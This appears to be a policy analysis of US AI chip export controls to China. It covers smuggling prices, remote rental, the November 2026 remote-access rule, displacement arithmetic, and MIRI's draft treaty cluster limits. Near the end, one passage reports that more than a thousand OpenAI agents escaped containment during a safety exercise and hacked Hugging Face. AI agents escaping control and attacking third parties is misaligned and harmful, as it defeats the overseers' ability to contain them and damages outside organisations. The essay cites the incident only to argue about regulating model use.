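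The rise in prices suggests that legal H200s had not drawn buyers away from smugglers. It is strong evidence that demand for smuggled chips exceeded supply at the old price, but it doesn't show how many chips smugglers sold. The reports mostly attribute the rise to tighter supply. The Chinese post cites US action against indirect shipping routes, and *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) also mentions a customs freeze. If they are right, smuggling may well have fallen in 2026, but because chips became harder to smuggle rather than because buyers had found a legal alternative.

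Demand was also strong. James reports that the price of servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled by June, to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were converting gaming chips for AI work. Many of the A100s had been in China since before the 2022 ban, so tougher border enforcement could not have reduced their number. Their price rose because more buyers were competing for whatever Nvidia chips they could find, including buyers who could no longer afford a B300.

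The prices also confirm how few buyers could get an H200. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H200 in 16-bit arithmetic, taking the B200's speed as a guide. At the price in the Hubei project, enough H200 servers to match one B300 server would cost about $850,000. The B300 has other advantages, such as faster memory and support for shorter number formats, but these probably wouldn't justify paying $2.8 million for a B300 server if H200s were freely available. These are mostly asking prices, so actual sale prices may have been lower.

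### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have had another legal option throughout, which is to rent chips located outside China and use them over the internet (remote access). Grunewald describes this as generally legal before November 2026 if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

Chinese companies that rent chips face no performance gap, because they can use the same Blackwell chips as American companies. Remote access should therefore appeal most to companies that train models, since the H20 served them poorly. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres by November 2025, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in the Korean news article *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026).

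Renting chips can come close to owning them, as it did with Megaspeed, which bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Nvidia found roughly 86,000 chips in its first audit, more than twice the number of H200s delivered to mainland China under licence.

Grunewald argues that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. A rough calculation with Epoch AI's figures suggests how that half might divide. Epoch AI puts the computing power that China had legally imported or produced itself by the end of 2025 at about four times its total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in smuggling allegations, or about 1.2 million. Smuggled and rented chips would have to add up to the same amount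 to make exactly half:

1,200,000 − 660,000 smuggled = 540,000 H100-equivalents rented

If "almost half" means 47%, the rented part falls to about 400,000. Either way, Chinese companies were renting nearly as much computing power as smugglers had brought in. The calculation mixes estimates from different dates, so it is only accurate to an order of magnitude. The two estimates also share some of their method, because Epoch AI used ranges from Grunewald's earlier work with Fist.

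### Different buyers, the same chips

Renting abroad and smuggling seem to have served mostly different buyers, judging by the known customers. Large technology companies rented abroad and reportedly avoided smuggled chips. Universities, local governments, small data centre operators and blacklisted organisations bought smuggled ones. A military laboratory has obvious reasons not to send its work to a data centre in Malaysia, even if the operator would accept it.

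Some companies rent smuggled chips inside China, so the division isn't complete. Moonshot, a leading developer, was one of them if the filings about it are accurate. Such a company could also rent chips abroad, and would probably rent more smuggled ones if it lost that option. Renting abroad may therefore have reduced demand for smuggled chips, especially from companies that train large models. But it clearly didn't satisfy all demand, because smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimates, while renting abroad was legal and widely used.

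Renting and smuggling are more closely linked on the supply side. An intermediary with a server in a Southeast Asian warehouse can rent it out through a local data centre or smuggle it across the border for resale, and will choose the more profitable option. *The Information*'s sources allege that Megaspeed did both, though the company denies smuggling. If a government makes it harder to rent chips to Chinese customers, some owners may sell them to smugglers instead, which could increase the supply of smuggled chips as well as the demand for them.

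### The November 2026 rule

The first restrictions on remote access to take hold in autumn 2025 came from Nvidia, before the US House of Representatives passed a bill against it in January 2026. By early November, Downing reports, Nvidia was requiring overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business for non-Chinese customers. Nvidia was then under heavy pressure over its relationship with Megaspeed. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as Megaspeed's chief executive that month during a board investigation.

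Within days, the government followed with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and has two main parts.

One part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million across linked data centres, which equals about 760 H100s or 300 to 330 B200s. A start-up could still rent enough for small projects, but a cluster for training a leading model would need a licence. Officials will consider applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial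 recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

The other part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

As in October 2023, the government restricted a legal substitute and tightened controls on diversion at the same time, so a higher price alone won't show whether demand for smuggled chips has grown.

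### The first weeks

Within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers were reportedly offering thousands of B300s. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that one reseller, GPU Mart, said the rule had caused a surge of B300 sales. This is consistent with owners trying to sell chips meant for Chinese tenants. 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, quotes a former Malaysian deputy trade minister who expected the rule to weaken demand for AI computing in the region's data centres, which would give owners another reason to sell.

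The reported price rose from $2.8 million to as much as $3.4 million over the same few weeks. If sales and prices both rose, demand for smuggled chips must have grown, as the pressure-valve hypothesis predicts when a legal outlet closes. But offers don't always lead to sales, GPU Mart has an interest in describing a busy market, and the two prices may come from different sellers. Prices were also rising steeply before the rule, though Nvidia's own limit on rentals could explain part of that rise.

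Some of the demand came from outside China. Stan reports that a Shenzhen vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes a Chinese company offering servers to Russian buyers. Chips that leave the rental market don't all go to China, and the price in Shenzhen partly reflects what buyers in other sanctioned countries will pay.

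Most existing rental agreements could also continue for now, because data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. In early December, few Chinese customers had therefore lost access to the chips they were renting.

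## How much computing power legal sales add, and how they can help smugglers

A government that puts a near-threshold chip back on sale may reduce smuggling and still leave China with more computing power than before. If legal sales add *L* units of computing power and displace smuggled chips at a rate *d*, then:

change in China's total = L × (1 − d)

The total falls only if *d* is greater than 1, which means that each unit sold legally keeps out more than one smuggled unit.

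Epoch AI estimates that the H20s China imported before the April 2025 block had as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s, measured in dense 8-bit arithmetic. Figures from the Institute for Progress give almost the same result, with 1.46 million H20s that each perform 296 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100.

| Displacement rate | Smuggled computing power kept out (H100-equivalents) | Net addition to China's total (H100-equivalents) |
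|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 198,000 |
| 0.5 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.9 | 198,000 | 22,000 |

At the higher displacement rates, the black market would have been much larger without the H20. In 2024 China bought about a million H20s, equivalent to 150,000 H100s, while smugglers brought in about 159,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate. If each H100-equivalent sold legally displaced 0.9 smuggled ones, smuggling would have been 85% higher without the H20. The H20 lowered China's total computing power only if smuggling would have nearly doubled without it.

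Smugglers might have managed that, since the computing power they supplied tripled the following year, but it is less likely that the H20's customers would have turned to them. The largest known orders came from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which reportedly avoided smuggled chips. Without the H20, these companies would probably have used more Chinese chips, rented more computing power abroad or gone without, so their H20 purchases probably didn't displace smuggling.

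### The answer depends on the unit

The H20 is so weak at arithmetic that the rate could exceed 1 for some buyers. A hundred H20s have the arithmetic capacity of 15 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 119. A company that generates text is limited by memory bandwidth, so it would need 119 smuggled H100s to replace them, which have eight times the arithmetic capacity. If buyers would have replaced more than one in eight H20s this way had the chip not been sold, its sale would have lowered China's total arithmetic capacity. But few buyers had reason to do so, because a smuggled H100 server cost almost three times what it was worth to such a company.

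The 1.46 million H20s have about as much memory bandwidth as 1.7 million H100s. For the displacement rate to reach even 0.5, smugglers would have had to bring in about 870,000 more H100s if the H20s had not been sold, which is several times everything they are estimated to have smuggled in 2024. So H20 sales almost certainly gave China much more capacity to run AI models, whatever their effect on its capacity to train them.

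Smuggled chips can also become a larger share of the computing power China acquires without any growth in the amount of smuggling. After the H20 block, CNAS (2025) warned that this share might become much larger. The loss of the H20s from the total could be enough to cause that.

### When legal sales end smuggling and the total still rises

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) models what would happen in 2026 if the United States allowed sales of the B30A, the proposed Blackwell chip for China. The table is based on that paper and counts computing power in B300-equivalents. The sales figure comes from the smallest export scenario, in which China buys 26% of the 4.34 million B300-equivalents that Nvidia planned to make. The last column shows the ratio of new computing power in the United States to new computing power in China.

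| Scenario for 2026 | Made in China | Smuggled | Bought legally | China's total | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 167,000 | 0 | 0 | 167,000 | 31 |
| No sales, some smuggling | 167,000 | 276,000 | 0 | 443,000 | 11.7 |
| B30A sales | 167,000 | 0 | 1,128,000 | 1,295,000 | 4.0 |

In the last scenario, legal sales eliminate smuggling, but China still gets nearly three times as much new computing power as it would with smuggling alone. The displacement rate has to be low when legal sales are much larger than the black market. Here it is only 0.24, because there are just 276,000 smuggled units to displace.

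The same limit applies to the H200. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, considered exports of three million H200s in 2026. Each does arithmetic as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Even if the sales had ended a black market of that size, they would have added more than 2.5 million H100-equivalents to China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that total at roughly 2.8 million, a figure that two analyses reached independently.

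When President Trump announced the H200 policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of chips sold would matter more than the decision to sell them. Only about 40,000 had been delivered to mainland China by November 2026, so the policy has added little computing power so far, even if none of those chips replaced a smuggled one.

Smuggled chips can also displace legal ones. Feith's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, *AI and the American Dream*, suggested that some Chinese buyers might be passing up the H200 because they could already get better chips through smuggling or remote access. Conversely, when Chinese customs held up H200s early in 2026, some companies reportedly considered the black market instead (Morales, *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*). Both accounts treat legal and smuggled chips as substitutes,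 but neither gives quantities.

### The case for legal sales

Nvidia had a financial interest in selling to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unsure if China would buy its H200 chips* reports Huang's statement that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to essentially zero. The US government also wanted a share of the revenue, first 15% of H20 sales and then 25% of H200 sales. It received little from the H20, because Nvidia sold roughly $50 million worth in the quarter after the deal, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

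Officials also hoped to keep China dependent on American technology. Developers usually program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's own software platform, and rewriting that code for another chip takes time and skill. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, spoke of keeping Chinese developers "addicted". AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that he defended the H20 as only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Nvidia similarly argued that controls on the H20 had not stopped China's progress in AI and had only held back American technological leadership, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*.

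Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing responded to the addiction comments by telling companies to stop buying the H20. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) adds a more lasting reason for China's refusal. The United States had allowed the H20, blocked it and allowed it again, so Chinese officials expected it to withdraw the H200 as soon as their companies relied on the chip. That expectation makes it harder for the United States to create dependence on its chips.

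Supporters outside government put more weight on China's own chip industry. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a technology policy think tank, argues that export bans give Chinese chipmakers a market free of American competition. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* makes a similar case, that scarcity spurs investment within China. This argument adds a term to the calculation. If each unit of legal sales also displaces *h* units of Chinese-made computing power, then:

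change in China's total = L × (1 − d − h)

McGuire and the Institute for Progress think *h* is close to zero, because Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, so Huawei can sell all the chips it makes even if the H20 is available. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and still found that it would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 2% in 2027.

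The two sides are partly talking about different years. Manufacturing limits are good evidence that *h* was small in 2025 and 2026. ITIF worries that guaranteed customers now will pay for better Chinese chips later, and Beijing seems to share that view, since it turned away chips that its own companies wanted. But Feith points out that China's drive for self-reliance began long before the chip controls, so it would probably have continued even with unlimited American imports. Legal sales therefore add computing power now and might reduce it years later.

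### The argument supporters did not make

Nvidia and US officials do not appear to have argued explicitly that legal sales would reduce smuggling. An article in the Washington Examiner lists three arguments for selling more chips to China: that Nvidia keeps better chips for American customers, that Chinese chips have already caught up, and that sales keep China addicted. Feith's testimony answers four common objections to export controls. Neither list includes smuggling, nor does a CNAS summary of the case for the H20.

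The argument that legal sales would shrink the black market may have been awkward for Nvidia. Making it meant conceding that the market was large, while Nvidia maintained that it could account for substantially all of Megaspeed's chips.

An opinion piece in The Hill opposing the sales came closer to making this argument. It objected that Chinese buyers who had relied on the black market would now get more chips, faster and at lower prices, directly from Nvidia. The objection assumes that legal chips displace smuggled ones. It also explains why the displacement rate might be below 1, since a buyer who pays less per unit of computing power can afford more of it than he would have smuggled.

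### The case against, and the option of renting

The Institute for Progress called for a ban on the H20 in April 2025, shortly before the government imposed one. It was concerned about the chip's value for inference and its use in large clusters. US rules already prohibited supplying even uncontrolled chips for a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system with at least 200 petaflops of single-precision performance in 41,600 cubic feet or less. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) The institute calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit in about 15,300 cubic feet. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, so they would have had to split them into almost 500 separate clusters to stay within the rule.

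That calculation uses the H20's speed in TF32, a faster format with reduced precision. At the chip's full 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations per second, a cluster could hold about 4,500 chips, and the companies would have needed about 300 clusters. The conclusion hardly changes, because AI companies prefer large clusters to hundreds of small ones. But the conclusion is an inference from the size of the order, because no one had inspected the buildings.

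A further objection is that a chip made for China may mean one fewer for a buyer in the US or elsewhere, because every leading AI chip needs some of the same scarce memory, packaging or factory capacity. The Institute for Progress reports that some customers in 2026 were offering twice the regular price to secure these inputs. If supply can't expand, legal sales reduce the US lead in computing power by more than they add to China's total.

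CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues for renting Chinese companies computing power through American cloud companies instead of selling them chips. Its case is that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip sold to China can't be recovered. Each renewal gives the United States a chance to negotiate, and American companies earn money both from selling the chips to cloud providers and from renting them out. Cloud companies can also check who their customers are.

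A rented chip gives Chinese companies as much computing power as one they own, but the United States could cut off access to it in a crisis. Feith also opposes chip sales but calls remote access a loophole, because most of the strategic benefit still goes to China. The November 2026 rule moved US policy towards Feith's position by requiring licences for much of this rental business. Renting also gives the United States control only if the data centre's operator is trustworthy, and the allegations against Megaspeed call that into question.

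### How legal chips might increase smuggling

Legal sales most plausibly help smugglers through software, which legal and smuggled Nvidia chips share. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) rejects the argument that chip sales will keep China dependent, but grants that CUDA creates some dependence on Nvidia. Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models they created in a single year on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*.

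This creates a conflict between two arguments for legal sales. If an inferior Nvidia chip keeps developers in China on CUDA, they will still want Nvidia's best chips when they need more speed, and only smugglers can supply those chips there. The better the addiction policy works, the more potential customers smugglers have.

However, the evidence shows only that developers depend on Nvidia, and legal sales may not be the main cause. Chinese companies already had A100s and H800s and could rent newer chips abroad, so they would have kept writing software for CUDA even without the H20. The dependence also isn't permanent. CNAS notes that Google and Anthropic moved much of their work off Nvidia's chips without political pressure, and Brookings reports that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's. Black-market sales fell in July 2025, which suggests that in the short term legal chips reduced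 demand for smuggled ones more than dependence on Nvidia raised it, and any longer-term increase remains conjecture.

Legal chips could also support the businesses that smugglers and their customers rely on. The H20 and H100 belong to the same generation, so a technician who can install or repair one can probably work on the other. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review outlet, found independent repair shops that salvaged parts from dead boards of banned chips, and middlemen who matched buyers with suppliers. The mixed orders that C4ADS found at Chinese universities suggest at least some dealers handle both legal and restricted goods.

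No one has shown that legal AI chips keep independent repair shops in business. Legal chips normally come with a warranty, so much of the shops' work may come from banned ones. If so, smuggling sustains the repair trade more than legal sales do.

Permitted chips may also make controlled ones harder to detect. If China could buy no Nvidia AI chips, any recent one found there would be suspect. Once it can buy some, investigators have to establish which model a company has and when it arrived. The dispute over whether DeepSeek owned smuggled H100s illustrates this difficulty, because the company also had H800s that it could have bought legally, but it doesn't show that legal chips helped anyone smuggle more.

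The idea that permitted models make controlled ones harder to spot in transit is also conjecture. The risk should be lower for the H200 because of its licensing and testing requirements. The Institute for Progress also recommends software that would estimate which country a chip is in from the time it takes to respond to a signal. Officials could combine this estimate with a record of each chip's model and permitted location to tell a legal chip in China from a smuggled one, as long as the chip stayed online.

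### Stockpiling before a ban

Companies that expect a ban buy early. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than $16 billion of H20s in early 2025, more than China bought in all of 2024. Some of those chips were for running DeepSeek's models rather than for stockpiling.

Chinese buyers received only part of what they ordered. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia produced about 460,000 H20s in 2025, about a third of the 1.3 million on order. This figure may overstate deliveries to China, because it includes H20 sales from a quarter in which Nvidia reported none to customers based in China.

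The size of the stockpile determines how long a ban takes to affect smuggling:

months of delay = extra chips bought early / chips normally bought per month

In 2024, China bought an average of about 83,000 H20s a month. If all 460,000 arrived between January and early April, that was about 185,000 more than it would have bought at the 2024 rate, enough for a little over two months. If they all arrived after late January, when Nvidia's financial year begins, the extra stock would have lasted about three months. The H20 block lasted three months, so the companies with the largest stocks could have waited out most of it without needing a substitute, though rising demand would have used up the chips sooner.

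If Nvidia had delivered the full 1.3 million chips, they would have lasted about 16 months at the 2024 rate. The US government acted before then, so any effect of the block on smuggling probably came sooner. Acting early also kept out of China a large amount of legal computing power that a longer notice period would have let in. Huawei benefited from such a delay in 2024. According to the Institute for Progress, plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rule appeared, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

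Advance notice increases smuggling when the coming rule targets the countries that smuggled chips pass through. In a submission to the US government in April 2025, the AI company Anthropic welcomed the H20 ban as a curb on stockpiling but warned that delaying the planned controls on other countries would leave time to smuggle chips through those countries. The alleged rush to ship servers in the Supermicro case fits that concern, since it came in the weeks before those controls were due to begin. Because such a rush increases smuggling before a rule takes effect and a stockpile of legal chips reduces it for a while afterwards, comparing the months just before and just after a ban can make the ban look better at reducing smuggling than it is.

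## What a global ban would leave legal

When the US government blocked the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies could still buy Huawei's chips, rent Nvidia's abroad or keep using the chips they already had. The most detailed proposals for a global ban would close some of these routes but keep several kinds of computing legal, including some that US export rules forbid.

### The drafts and their numbers

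The proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes the revised text that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025.

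Both drafts limit how many AI chips anyone may keep without monitoring. They measure holdings in H100-equivalents, using the same TPP formula as the US export rules and counting a TPP of 15,840 as one H100. A set of AI chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster. Countries that join would have 120 days to move every such cluster into facilities they declare to inspectors. Smaller holdings may stay where they are, unmonitored.

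The other limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The table shows how long each amount of training would take on the largest cluster that needs no monitoring.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, with approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
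| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Over 5 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited | Over 6 months |

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real training run achieves. The first time in the table comes from:

10²² / (16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.58 million seconds ≈ 18 days

The prohibited level is 100 times higher, so reaching it takes 100 times as long. These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, the same chips would need only about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. Even so, few people would wait two years for a model that others had surpassed before the run began. Inspectors can't see what happens on a small private cluster, but the two limits together let them be fairly sure that it is too slow to matter.

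The training limits are low by recent standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could legally train either model again, but people could keep using both, because the drafts restrict the training of new models and leave existing ones available.

### Where the versions differ

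Both 2025 texts use the same numbers but differ in who applies them. The draft for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies creates an international agency with a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority vote. In the November version, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

The November revision also makes medium-sized training runs harder to get approved. The book's draft lets a developer who reports a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. The revision requires approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. But its restrictions on research are somewhat narrower. They concentrate on research that would advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, while the book's draft covers any improvement to frontier methods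 that makes AI more capable or more efficient.

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) repeats the limits, as does the conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues (15 July 2026), which refers readers to the full paper for the text of the agreement. The November 2025 draft is therefore still the one to examine, and its drafters describe its figures as best guesses.

### Counting the cluster instead of the chip

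US export rules apply their main thresholds to each chip separately, so a company may generally buy as many near-threshold chips as it likes, apart from the restriction on supercomputers. MIRI's drafts add up the chips instead:

number of chips × TPP per chip ≤ 16 × 15,840 = 253,440

Weaker chips still count toward the limit, but each one counts for less. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368, counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, so 107 of them fit under the limit and a 108th would make the whole set a covered cluster.

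| Chip | H100-equivalents each | Most that could stay unmonitored | Their combined memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 107 | 428 |
| A800 | 0.32 | 50 | 100 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 16 | 54 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 16 | 77 |
| B200 | 2.3–2.5 | 6–7 | 48–56 |

A single server with eight B200s, the product that buyers on China's black market most wanted in mid-2025, would exceed the limit. Two servers with eight H100s each would just fit within it.

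Slowing the interconnect, as Nvidia did with the A800, wouldn't get around the ban either. Under the drafts, chips in the same place count together however slowly they communicate. Chips in different places also count together if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second (about 3 gigabytes per second), or if they work on the same task. The book's draft lists Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a covered cluster, so the rule doesn't favour Chinese chips over American ones.

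However, the last column of the table shows that one near-threshold advantage would survive. The limit does not cover memory bandwidth, and neither did the US thresholds of 2022 and 2023. A company that filled its allowance with H20s would have as much memory bandwidth as 128 H100s, and memory bandwidth usually limits text generation. Complete servers containing those H20s would cost about $2.2 million at the May 2024 price. A private company could then run existing models on a much larger scale than "16 H100s" suggests, though this would not help anyone train a forbidden model, which is what the drafters most want to prevent. A new chip with even more memory relative to its arithmetic speed would increase the advantage, although both drafts restrict research into more efficient AI chips.

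Owners could also try to get around the cluster limit by splitting up their chips. The drafts forbid countries to break up clusters to avoid the rule, and they prohibit combining small holdings or rotating them between sites to escape monitoring. Splitting would be impractical on a large scale anyway. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China by the end of 2025 would fill more than 41,000 separate holdings of the maximum size. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would need 128 holdings, and the company could no longer use the chips together to train a model.

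### What would disappear

The table compares a Chinese company's options under US export policy in December 2026 with its options under the November draft, assuming China had joined.

| Option | US export policy | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Large private cluster of chips below the US thresholds | Generally legal | Only in a monitored facility |
| Large private cluster of Chinese-made chips | Legal in China | Only in a monitored facility |
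| Large rented cluster abroad | Now needs a licence | Only in a monitored facility |
| Up to 16 H100s of its own | Needs a licence for any number | Legal without monitoring |
| A few gaming cards | Widely available | Legal without monitoring |
| Existing models on top-end chips in a data centre | Possible through limited rental | Legal with monitoring |

A global ban would most obviously rule out private clusters of near-threshold chips, the substitute for smuggled chips that the A800, H800 and H20 provided. Huawei's chips would be subject to the same limit. The drafts would also stop AI chip production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor, so a country could not escape the limit by making its own chips.

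Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad, but not to train large models without oversight. Under the agreement, a data centre in Malaysia would follow the same training limits as one in China. If Malaysia stayed outside the agreement, members would by default refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. A country outside the agreement that kept the chips it already had would risk sanctions or, as a last resort, military action if others had credible evidence that it was using them to pursue superintelligence.

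The trade in used and broken chips would shrink too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would treat a defective or surplus chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and would prohibit salvaging or reselling its parts without permission. Independent repair shops that now recover components from broken boards would need authorisation for much of their work.

### Small clusters

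The right to keep a small cluster matters because, under US rules, an exporter needs a licence to send even one H100 to China. Under MIRI's agreement, a professor in Beijing with eight H200s would be well within the limit, as would the Hefei institute and the Xi'an medical university that each sought eight. The tenders for 384, 1,024 and more than 8,000 H200s would be far above it.

MIRI describes 16 H100s as roughly the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues put the chips' cost at about $500,000 in 2025. The owner could train small models freely, adapt existing ones within the 10²² limit, or run a large open model such as gpt-oss-120B. That model's roughly 120 billion parameters take up 240 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A private group could therefore legally run a model whose training took 500 times as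 many operations as the group could use in an unreported training run of its own.

It is less clear how someone would buy such a cluster. The drafts require inspectors to track newly made AI chips until they are installed in declared clusters. On a strict reading, every new data-centre chip would go to a monitored facility, and private buyers would be left with the existing stock. But the drafts also direct governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales so that nobody builds up a covered cluster unnoticed, which suggests some private sales would continue. Sales between member countries would have a presumption of approval. The details of these rules would matter a lot, as they did for the H200 in 2026.

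National export controls could cause the same problem. The agreement presumes approval for sales between members, but the United States might insist on keeping its restrictions on China as a condition of joining. A Chinese university could then lawfully own 16 H100s under the agreement but have no lawful way to import them.

### Consumer graphics cards

Gaming cards would remain the easiest substitute to obtain. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An ordinary owner could not cross the limit by accident, because reaching it would take roughly 48 to 160 such computers.

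A large collection of gaming cards could be restricted, because the drafts' definition of an AI chip may include hardware designed for other purposes but effective for AI. Chinese buyers were already converting gaming cards for AI work in 2026, and a business doing this on a large scale would have to move its cards into a monitored facility. The book's draft also restricts research into training methods for consumer hardware, so people could own the cards but might not be allowed to develop better ways of training models on them.

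### Monitored access

For most companies, a data centre under inspection would provide far more legal computing power than a private cluster. The agreement doesn't require governments to take over the chips, so a large data centre could stay privately owned and keep serving customers. The owner of a smaller cluster could move it into a monitored building and use it remotely.

Inspectors would have to verify that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones above the limits. They could use cameras, power measurements and records of each task, and could repeat some tasks to check the records. They could also slow the connections between chips. Training needs much more communication between chips than inference does, so slower connections would make large-scale training impractical but still allow inference.

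If inspectors could not tell permitted work from prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Monitored access would therefore depend on still-immature verification methods as well as on the legal text. Operators might also have to accept limits on arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, which would make the chips less valuable to their customers.

A buyer's identity would matter less under a global ban than it does under US rules. The January 2026 policy bars Chinese military users from receiving H200s or using them remotely, whatever they plan to do with them. MIRI's drafts restrict activities rather than users, and allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites. A military laboratory could keep a large cluster if inspectors could verify that it was not training prohibited models, though it might not trust American inspectors.

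A Chinese company that only wants to run existing models could have a better legal option than it does now. It could use B200s in a monitored data centre, subject to any remaining US controls, and would have no performance gap to make up. A company that wants to train a new leading model would have no legal option left in any member country. The premise that a ban leaves no substitute therefore holds for frontier training but not for most other uses of AI chips.

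The authorities could make exceptions by approving larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. They could also decide that running existing models had become too dangerous to leave largely unrestricted. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (September 2026) describes an earlier incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The harm came from running the agents, so a limit on new training would not stop others like them. A ban would also leave in use whatever models exist when it takes effect, and these become more capable the longer governments wait.

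### Limits that may fall

The legal limits could become stricter after the agreement begins. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a cluster that is too small to train a dangerous model today could later be large enough. Both drafts let the head of the inspection body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

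A coalition that wanted a private cluster to remain equally incapable would have to reduce its size as algorithms improved:

limit after *t* years = 16 / *r*^*t*

Here *r* is the factor by which the necessary computing power falls each year. Historically, *r* has been about 3. At that rate, the limit would fall to 5.3 H100-equivalents after one year and 1.8 after two. It would reach the level of ordinary consumer PCs in roughly three and a half to four and a half years.

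The rate may be much higher. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing power needed to match an existing model's abilities might fall as much as 60-fold a year, which it called "catch-up" progress. At that rate the limit would fall to the level of consumer PCs in about a year. Applying this rate to the limit is pessimistic, because the agreement would restrict the research that produces such progress, and matching existing models is not the same as surpassing them. But the 16-chip limit dates from 2025, and algorithms have kept improving without those restrictions, so a ban that began in 2027 might well start with a lower limit.

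Governments could not lower the threshold indefinitely, because a few chips in an office are easy to hide, unlike a data centre with 100,000. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces a paper on verification, raises the possibility that every policy has a "breakdown point", a size below which training runs are too small to regulate. If so, small clusters and gaming cards would remain available even after they became illegal, and a coalition might prefer to tolerate them.

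### A stricter limit and a different kind of ban

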